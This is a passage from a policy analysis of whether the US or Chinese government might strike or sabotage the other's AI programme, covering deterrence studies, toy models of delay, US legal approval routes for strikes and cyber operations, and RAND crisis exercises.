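In public, the two governments have been moving towards talks. Trump and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further discussion. After they met again in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. The Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Stokes had said before the September talks that the best realistic result would be for both sides to find them constructive.

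An incident channel between the American and Chinese governments could be useful even if they never agree to limit AI. Covert sabotage works partly because the victim cannot tell it from an accident, so a government that expects sabotage may mistake an accident for an attack. If a large Chinese training run failed during a crisis, officials in Beijing would need a way to ask Washington about it and a reason to believe the answer.

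## Could a strike stop a rival AI programme?

A strike on a large AI programme would probably delay it by months rather than stop it. Nobody has attacked one, so this judgement rests on arguments and simple models. A government might still attack if it were frightened enough of what the finished system could do, but attacking a nuclear-armed rival would be an enormous risk to take for a short delay.

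### When leaders would be most tempted

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) assumes that rapid progress towards AGI continues and examines how governments might respond. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables in its framework in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. "Conflict" includes a stronger rival making excessive demands as well as going to war.

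In the toy model, the expected shift is the fall from *p*, the chance of winning now, to *q*, the chance of winning later. The cost is *c*, and a belief that conflict is inevitable raises the chance that the rival is dangerous.

Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country to keep its lead. Leaders would also have to believe that force could prevent this without causing a general war. Few governments are likely to believe all of this, which fits the finding that war is unlikely in absolute terms.

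The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that finding and repeats a more surprising one, that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A country that already had AGI would know what the system could do and might expect it to help win the war. A country that was behind would seem to have more to fear, but it would have to act on a forecast. The closest precedent is the American atomic monopoly, and Truman did not attack to preserve it.

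### How large and lasting would the lead be?

The motive for attack is strongest if the first country to build AGI could dominate the others permanently. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that this is possible. The leading country would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which against a nuclear power means disabling almost every weapon. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to do this and that dozens of warheads might survive an attempt.

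Other analysts worry that AI could find hidden submarines and missile launchers, or make missile defence almost perfect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports this worry and James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat such methods. It adds that even an unjustified fear of a disarming attack could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

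Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would be less revolutionary than many people expect, so conflict over it should be unlikely. One reason is that enemies in war quickly learn to be unpredictable, which limits what superior intelligence can achieve. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a genius has no advantage over someone who chooses at random. The argument is good for tactics but weaker for weapons, since a country with much better weapons could win even if its moves were easy to predict.

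The speed of the change also affects the risk of attack. Clark explains that countries that are behind may feel they have time to catch up if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, but may not if AI systems rapidly improve themselves. A very fast change, however, could be over before a rival noticed it. Delaney thinks a change lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. On this view, the risk of attack is greatest at intermediate speeds.

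A lead might also be temporary, because a rival could steal the leading programme's models or catch up by its own efforts. Participants in the AGI exercises run by Predd and colleagues wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether the first country to develop AGI would have a lasting advantage. RAND's summary *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about this could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger they cannot measure.

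### How an AI programme differs from a reactor

The nuclear attacks covered earlier had a few large targets, and even those were hard to assess. An AI programme would be harder still:

| | Reactor or enrichment plant | Large AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | The building, and more if inspectors have access | The buildings and signs of their power use, but not what the chips are computing |
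| Sites that matter | Often only a few | Usually more, and some can take over from others |
| What survives a strike | Scientists, designs and any hidden material | Researchers, methods, copies of models and chips elsewhere |
| Recovery | Often years | Perhaps weeks if other chips can do the work, much longer if they can't |
| Visible threshold | Starting a reactor, or testing a bomb | None that governments agree on |

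Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same programme and disagree about who was ahead. Delaney thinks Chinese spies could follow American technical progress fairly well, but that it would be much harder to predict what an unprecedented technology would do once it worked.

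A trained model is a set of files that its developers can copy and run elsewhere. Iran's missing uranium poses a similar problem for an attacker, although Iran cannot copy uranium. To keep a rival from getting a particular model, the attacker would have to strike before training ended, when it would know least about what the model could do.

Another difficulty is the lack of a clear threshold. Israel could bomb Osirak before Iraq started the reactor, but Delaney argues that no single point marks when an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. A government could expand its data centres and training runs gradually, so that its rival never had an obvious reason to act. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt frontier AI development, notes that the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) does not precisely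 define its red line. Peter Wildeford, another analyst who doubts that mutual sabotage would work, contrasts AI's gradual and partly hidden progress with a missile launch, which is hard to mistake.

Delaney gives two replies to this objection. The first is that ambiguity can also deter, because a government that does not know where the line is may stay well away from it. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. The second is that an attacker could show its limits by starting with minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate. Both replies apply better to cyberattacks than to bombing, because bombing could start a war before the two sides had understood each other.

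*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), also from MIRI, argues that threats of sabotage can keep AI development slow only while governments can see and damage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher believe they probably can today, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage the projects. That balance seems hard to maintain deliberately.

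### An illustration of the delay

The delay a strike causes depends heavily on what the surviving sites can do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has ten equal sites and needs six months to train a model on all ten, which is 60 site-months of work. If an attacker destroys four sites before training begins, the other six need ten months.

| What happens | Training time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
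| All ten sites are for training; no attack | 6 months | None |
| All ten sites are for training; four are lost at the start | 10 months | 4 months |
| All ten are for training; four are lost halfway, but a saved copy survives | 8 months | 2 months |
| All ten are for training; four are lost halfway and no copy survives | 13 months | 7 months |
| Five sites are for training and five serve customers; four training sites are lost | Just over 12 months, against 12 without the attack | Little more than the time to restart |

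In the last case, the rival moves training to four of the sites that had been serving customers, which leaves only one site for customers. The rival loses most of its AI services and the income from them, but a government that believed it was in a race for survival would probably accept that loss. It might even respond to the strike by taking over the remaining chips and giving them all to its best developer.

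Real sites differ in size, and some chips that serve customers would be poorly suited to training. The example also leaves out new construction. Suppose instead that a country has 10 units of computing power, doubles its total every year, and loses 4 units today. If new chips still arrive on the old schedule, the country will reach 20 units about three months late and 40 units about seven weeks late. Even if it lost 9 of its 10 units, it would reach 20 about six months late.

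Growth could slow after an attack. Investors might refuse to pay for buildings that an enemy could bomb, and the target country might be unable to buy enough chips. An attacker could also keep destroying new sites as they opened. But that would be a long campaign against another country's territory, and it would face Waltz's old objection that a preventive attacker must be ready to repeat the attack or occupy the country.

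### How the delay compares with the American lead

A delay of a few months would matter most if the race were close. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. Epoch AI, judging by the models themselves, estimated a lead of months. Both estimates can be right, because advances in training methods can spread quickly from one country to the other. Neither estimate shows which country would reach AGI first, since that might depend on a method nobody has found yet.

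If China delayed the American programme by four months, it would close half of an eight-month American lead but only a sixth of a two-year lead. The United States would extend its existing lead by delaying China's programme for the same period.

Supporters of a strike could argue that even a short delay might decide the race. A strike on China in 1964 would only have postponed its bomb. But if the first country to build superintelligence would dominate for good, delaying a rival by slightly more than its lead could change which country wins.

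This is the best argument for a limited strike, but it assumes the victim does not strike back in kind. If both countries lost four months, the rival would still be ahead and the two would be at war. The attacker would also need to know its rival's lead to within a few months, and the available estimates are much less precise than that.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon

Iran's attacks in March 2026 showed how easily drones can damage a data centre. Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Cloud services in the region failed or slowed. Amazon warned that recovery would take time and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

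Customers who could move their work elsewhere lost much less than the buildings were worth. A company training AI models could sometimes move its work too, but a large training run needs far more specialised chips in one place than an ordinary business does.

The attacks are weak evidence of what would happen if China or the United States struck the other's data centres. Iran hit commercial sites in small neighbouring states without nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, so it had less to fear from provoking them further. Nothing suggests that the strikes delayed anyone's progress towards AGI.

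### What an attack on a nuclear power would cost

In the toy model, the two-year delay estimated for Iran's nuclear programme was worth about 1.4, while a four-month delay is worth only about 0.25. Nuclear retaliation counts as a loss of 30, so even a 1% chance of it adds an expected loss of 0.3, which is more than the four-month delay is worth. At that risk, the strike would be a mistake even if it were certain to work and did no other harm.

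People who expect superintelligence to bring permanent domination would say that the model far understates the stakes. If everything in dispute were worth ten times as much, the delay would be worth about 2.5, and the attacker could accept up to about an 8 per cent chance of retaliation. That limit would still be hard to meet in an attack on a nuclear power's territory, because no one could be confident that the risk was so low.

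Delaney gives several reasons why China might decide not to attack. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. AI facilities are closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so an attack meant to be limited could look like the start of a larger one. China might also expect to copy American advances soon after they appeared, making an attack unnecessary. Cyberattacks would be much less dangerous, since governments already carry them out, but the victim could often repair the damage and close the gap in its defences.

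A government can make its AI programme harder to attack by spreading out its data centres, protecting them and keeping spare capacity, as Burdette and Demelash recommend. These measures would eventually make a strike less useful, but a rival that saw the work under way might decide to attack before it was finished.

### Must a stronger rival be an enemy?

A rival has much less reason to attack if it expects the leading country to leave it alone. Patell and Guest write that America's adversaries may doubt three claims: that AI can bring a decisive advantage at all, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten their survival. The threat is real only if all three are true.

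If the three claims are equally likely and independent, each has to be about 75 per cent likely for the chance that all three are true to reach the toy model's 42 per cent threshold for attack. A modest chance of nuclear retaliation would raise the war cost from 2 to 6. The threshold would then be about 78 per cent, and each claim would have to be about 92 per cent likely.

The United States could try to lower these probabilities by showing restraint. Public promises would help a little, but Patell and Guest see two problems with them. A country that becomes overwhelmingly powerful may be able to break a promise without the serious consequences it would face today. The people who made the promise may also change their minds or leave office. American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it.

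Patell and Guest therefore also discuss measures that would make it harder to attack rivals, including rules written into the AI systems themselves. They admit that US restraint would be hard to guarantee if the country were certain to gain such power alone. But a frightened government needs only enough reassurance to make waiting look better than war, and it may need that only until it can catch up.

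### Delaney's estimate for MAIM

Delaney combines several of these doubts into a rough estimate of whether MAIM would work. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is ahead and China is threatening sabotage. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that it would sabotage the American programme and delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

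Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, which is Delaney's estimate for the whole sequence, not the chance that a single strike would succeed. The three figures are personal judgements, and small changes to them make a large difference to the result. It would be 15 per cent if each were ten points lower and about 39 per cent if each were ten points higher.

The chance that the United States would back down is especially hard to judge. Delaney thinks the American public would much rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world, and that China might offer to limit its own AI programme in return. But American leaders could see giving way as weakness, or assume that China was bluffing. They might also continue the programme in underground or widely separated data centres. Delaney replies that computing power is still concentrated in a few places, and that protecting it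 would be slow and expensive. A rival could also claim to have tampered with American models, which might make the armed forces afraid to rely on them.

### What the game models add

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to study why the US and Chinese governments might sabotage each other even if both would do better by cooperating. He starts with the prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment developed at RAND in the 1950s, in which each player gains by betraying the other, no matter what the other does. In Root's version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both governments choose sabotage.

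A simplified example with invented payoffs shows why. Each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Sabotage is then the better choice whether the rival cooperates (5 rather than 3) or sabotages (1 rather than 0).

Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of striking first, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is unexpected, because repetition usually helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. The threat of punishment is much weaker when one side might win the race for good, since the winner would no longer have to fear it.

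The outlook improves when Root includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of an AI system or letting terrorists obtain one. Suppose, in the simplified example, that sabotage by either side speeds up a reckless race and lowers both countries' payoffs by 3. A country that sabotages a cooperative rival now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. But if the rival sabotages, responding in kind gives −2 while cooperating gives −3. Each country should therefore cooperate if it expects the other to, and sabotage otherwise.

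Root's games show how mistrust could lead to sabotage, but he has to choose the payoffs, and he treats each country as a single player. In the United States, private companies make many of the important decisions about AI. The games also can't show whether sabotage would work in practice. If a strike would delay a rival by only a few months and might start a nuclear war, its payoff could be so low that neither government would choose it, even if they didn't trust each other.

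## How would civilians control planning against a rival AI programme?

An attack that delayed China's AI programme by a few months at the risk of nuclear war should fail any careful review. Whether it received such a review would depend partly on its form, because US law has different rules for who must approve a military strike, a covert action or a military cyber operation, and whom they must tell.

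### Three legal routes

The president would order a strike himself. Government lawyers hold that he needs approval from Congress only when the fighting amounts to "war" in the constitutional sense. In *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations*, Chesney explains that this depends largely on whether American troops would face significant danger for a substantial time. By that test, neither the bombing of Libya in 2011 nor the 2018 strikes on Syria amounted to war.

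The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities", and generally to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. Presidents have read "hostilities" narrowly too. In 2011 the State Department's legal adviser argued that the Libyan operation did not qualify, partly because it was unlikely to escalate. No one could honestly say that about bombing China. But Congress did not stop the war with Iran in 2026, and it would have even less chance of stopping a strike that ended in one night.

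A covert action is an operation abroad in which the government intends to hide its role, such as recruiting an engineer to ruin a Chinese training run. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* bars the president from authorising one without a "finding", a formal decision that the operation serves American foreign policy and is important to national security. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, which has the same title, the finding must be in writing, or be put in writing within 48 hours in an emergency, and cannot approve anything that has already happened.

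The president must normally report the finding to the two congressional intelligence committees before the operation begins (Congressional Research Service, *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*). In extraordinary circumstances the president can tell only the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each chamber and of the two committees. They can object but have no veto. The finding must also disclose any significant part played by outsiders, but this does not cover government contractors (Congressional Research Service, 2019), so an AI company that helped under contract might not appear in it.

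A secret military cyberattack on a data centre would not require the president to sign a finding, although it closely resembles a covert action, which does. The law exempts "traditional military activities" from the covert-action rules, and in 2018 Congress specified that secret, deniable military cyber operations qualify. Either the president or the secretary of defense must still authorise the attack.

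Some of the rules in force in 2026 are secret. A classified presidential directive of 2018, NSPM-13, let the military begin cyber operations without prior White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported that officials planned to re-examine the directive alongside a new cyber strategy. The White House released the strategy in March 2026 but has not announced a replacement for the directive. In August 2026, Wiley Rein's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* still used the directive as its point of comparison. The secretary can probably still approve many operations alone, but outsiders cannot know which.

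The defence secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about a "sensitive" cyber operation within 48 hours after it happens. Under the current U.S. Code, an operation is sensitive if it targets a country that American forces are not openly fighting and is rated at least medium on one of several measures, including unintended damage, the chance of detection and the chance of political retaliation. The secretary can also count other operations as sensitive.

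| Route | Who must approve | What Congress hears |
|---|---|---|
| Military strike | President | A report within 48 hours, if the president accepts that forces have entered hostilities |
| Covert action | President, in a written finding | Notice to the intelligence committees, usually beforehand, or to eight leaders |
| Military cyber operation | President or secretary of defense | Notice to the defence committees within 48 hours afterwards if it is "sensitive"; quarterly briefings on offensive and significant operations |

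Trump created a fourth arrangement on 12 August 2026, but it would not cover an attack on a Chinese laboratory. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allows vetted companies to hack foreign criminal groups under government supervision. The memo excludes hackers directed by states, according to Stanciuc's *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (2026).

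### Why the quietest route may get the least review

Congress began requiring findings in 1974 so that presidents could no longer deny knowing about an operation. Chesney argues that a president who must take personal responsibility has a strong reason to screen out reckless ideas, and that the vetting lets departments such as State object. A secretary of defense who approves a cyber operation may hear only from his own department.

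A secretary would be very unlikely to sabotage China's leading AI company without asking the president. The attack would almost certainly be rated at least medium for risk of retaliation, so Congress would hear about it within 48 hours. The bigger gap in oversight is in the preparation. To damage a data centre through its network, American hackers would first have to get in and stay hidden, perhaps for months. Chesney explains that a break-in mainly to gather information counts as intelligence collection, even though the same access could later be used to cause damage. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that cyber preparations for a conventional attack may also escape the 48-hour rule. The intelligence committees should hear about significant spying, but they might not realise they were looking at the first stage of an attack.

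There are good reasons to approve cyber operations quickly. In 2018 members of Congress complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" arguing over approval for them, and most are far less dangerous than sabotaging a rival's AI programme. They can also replace more violent action. After Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, the White House reportedly considered missile strikes, and Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, disrupted Iranian systems. Chesney thinks this helped calm the crisis. But rules designed for frequent, limited operations are poorly suited to one that could start a war with China.

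### Five questions for an AI option

Suppose intelligence officials tell a president that a Chinese company may build AGI within a year. The Pentagon proposes to disable four of the company's ten known data centres with cyberattacks on their cooling systems, and to bomb any that keep running. Civilians could ask many of the questions that Kennedy's staff asked about the war plan in 1961 and that Robert Johnson asked about a strike on China in 1964.

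Civilians should begin with what the government knows and how it knows it. Satellites can show that a data centre exists and is running, and trade records may show how many chips the company has bought. Neither shows how close its researchers are to AGI. For that the government would need spies, intercepted messages or the company's own claims, and it could easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company has a 5 per cent chance of success within the year, and that a report of a breakthrough is four times as likely if the breakthrough is real. One report raises the chance to about 17 per cent. Two independent reports raise it to about 46 per cent, just above the toy model's 42 per cent threshold for attacking when war would do little damage. If both reports came from the same engineer, the chance is still about 17 per cent.

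The plan leaves six known sites untouched, along with the researchers and any saved copies of the model. The company may also rent chips in other countries, and attacking those would bring other governments into the conflict. Reviewers should ask planners to estimate how much of the company's computing power they have not found, and to explain how they would find out if that estimate was wrong. In 1964 American analysts did not know what the site at Jiuquan was for, although workers there had assembled China's first bomb. A cyberattack could also miss targets that planners were sure of hitting, because the company might find the intruders and shut them out the day before.

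Planners may then estimate a long delay, and reviewers should ask what the estimate measures. A ruined cooling system might take six months to replace, while the company could resume training elsewhere within weeks. The estimates after the 2025 strikes on Iran similarly confused the time needed to rebuild a plant with the time needed to restart the work. Reviewers should also ask what the United States would do with the delay. Four months might be valuable if American engineers needed them to finish a particular defence, but much less so if nobody had a plan for using them.

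China could retaliate against an attack on its AI programme. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian for cyber policy, told a House committee in April that China was securing access to American critical infrastructure so that it could disrupt it later (Sutton (2026)). China could use that access to cut power to American data centres or many other sites. Kennedy wanted to know how quickly Soviet missiles could be launched, and a president considering such an attack would need to know how quickly China could retaliate and whether he could still call the attack off. SAC could recall its bombers after a false alarm, but a president could not recall software after it had damaged equipment or spread to a hospital's network.

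Finally, the threat might be false, and the government might never find out. Inspectors could search Iraq for the missing weapons after the invasion because American forces occupied the country, but nobody could search a Chinese company after an attack on its data centres. Supporters could claim that the attack had prevented AGI because none had appeared. Before any attack, reviewers should insist on writing down what they would expect to see afterwards if the company had not been close to AGI.

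### Interested companies, unclear signs and haste

In the 1940s a government body, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the bombs and the secrets of how they worked, but private companies now hold much of the best evidence about advanced AI. Government analysts judging a Chinese claim would probably ask American developers whether it was plausible, and those developers might gain money, electricity or looser regulation if the answer frightened the president. Their engineers could be honest and still overestimate a technology they have spent their careers building. Air force intelligence had a similar problem when assessing the supposed Soviet missile lead in the late 1950s.

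Officials will still need evidence from AI companies, because few of them could judge a frontier model without help. The government can partly check this evidence by testing models itself, asking competing firms and consulting scientists with no stake in the answer. It would have much less chance to test a Chinese model before release.

Even good evidence might not settle whether AGI is near, because governments have not agreed on what would show it. Tracking what goes into AI systems as well as how well they perform, as the CNAS study recommends, would help. But one of a president's advisers could still use "AGI" to mean a system that could do most office work, while another used it to mean a system that could disarm China.

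Haste would make these disagreements more dangerous. An adviser who thinks the first country to reach AGI will dominate permanently may see a month of review as lost time. Sometimes a quick decision is necessary, but claiming a deadline is also an effective way to avoid questions, so reviewers should test the deadline as carefully as the target list.

Cyber operations may be the easiest option to misread, even though they look the safest. Sutton told Congress that they can disrupt an enemy's decisions and "create windows of opportunity for the Joint Force to exploit", and cited the operation in Venezuela, which combined several kinds of attack. Chinese officers who found American software in a data centre's power controls could reasonably fear that missiles would follow. American officials read Chinese intrusions in the same way. Sutton described the ones in American infrastructure as a sign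 that China was preparing for a possible future conflict, although China had not used them to turn anything off.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has tried to find out how American officials might handle such a crisis through its "Day After" exercises, which began with studies of nuclear proliferation. *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six 1995 exercises about an imaginary conflict with Iran that involved attacks on information systems. In the AGI version, players act as the Principals Committee, the National Security Council's cabinet-level meeting, which advises the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser.

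By October 2025 RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, who works on the project. The players included policymakers, researchers and people from industry. They spent more than 1,400 hours in total, which implies about thirteen players a session.

The scenario closest to a preventive strike is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Players learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had passed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI, and asked for government support. Predd and colleagues report that players had to judge whether the company's claim and China's timetable were believable. Players also argued about what was slowing the American companies down. Many wanted more investment and looser energy rules, and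 some suggested giving the companies sensitive or even classified data.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to obstruct China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. They had all seen the same scenario, so the advice a president received would depend heavily on whom he invited. Players' estimates of how long the government had to act depended partly on how they defined AGI. The players who wanted to bypass normal procedures were those who believed in a first-mover advantage, so the people who think the stakes are highest may also be the most willing to skip the review.

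These results are weak evidence of what a real government would do. Six sessions are too few for meaningful percentages, and none of the players would have to face the consequences of a war. The players received intelligence reports that China had chosen to pursue AGI, which is one of the hardest things to establish in reality. Two hours is also very little time to examine a plan. The exercises are better evidence of what officials would argue about and what information they would lack. RAND's other AGI exercises cover different dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports on exercises about a biological threat.

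### Should staffs draft options in advance?

The best reason to study an attack early is that the study may show that the attack is a bad idea. Robert Johnson had months to find the weaknesses in a strike on China. Kennedy did not learn that an air strike would probably miss some of the missiles in Cuba until General Sweeney told him during the crisis. A president without a prepared option may also have to use one designed for another purpose, as Kennedy would have had to do over Berlin. Early work can also show which evidence is missing while there is still time to collect it.

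But a prepared option can attract supporters. Officers who have spent years solving a difficult problem will want to believe in their solution, and a president in a hurry may prefer a finished plan to a vague alternative. Even so, presidents can leave such a plan unused for years, as they did with the plan for attacking Fordow.

Planning can also alarm the rival, as the Chinese reaction to the CNAS study showed. Keeping the plans secret would avoid that reaction for a while, but a leak would look far worse than a published study. Secrecy would also exclude many of the people best able to find mistakes in the plans.

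How much this matters depends on what "drafting" involves. Planners can draft a bombing plan without touching the target, but a cyber option usually requires prior access to the target's network. The United States would therefore have to carry out part of the operation before deciding whether to attack. If China discovered the intrusion, it would have no reason to believe that the president was still undecided.

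The case for an exercise or a written study is therefore fairly strong, especially if some of the participants have no stake in the plan. The case for entering Chinese data centres to prepare sabotage is much weaker. If it is done, the president should approve it personally and tell the intelligence committees beforehand, as he would for a covert action, even if the law lets the secretary of defense approve it alone. The staffs should also have to compare every attack with ways of living with a Chinese AGI, such as the defences that Frelinger and Mueller recommend, because otherwise the president might be choosing only between kinds of attack.
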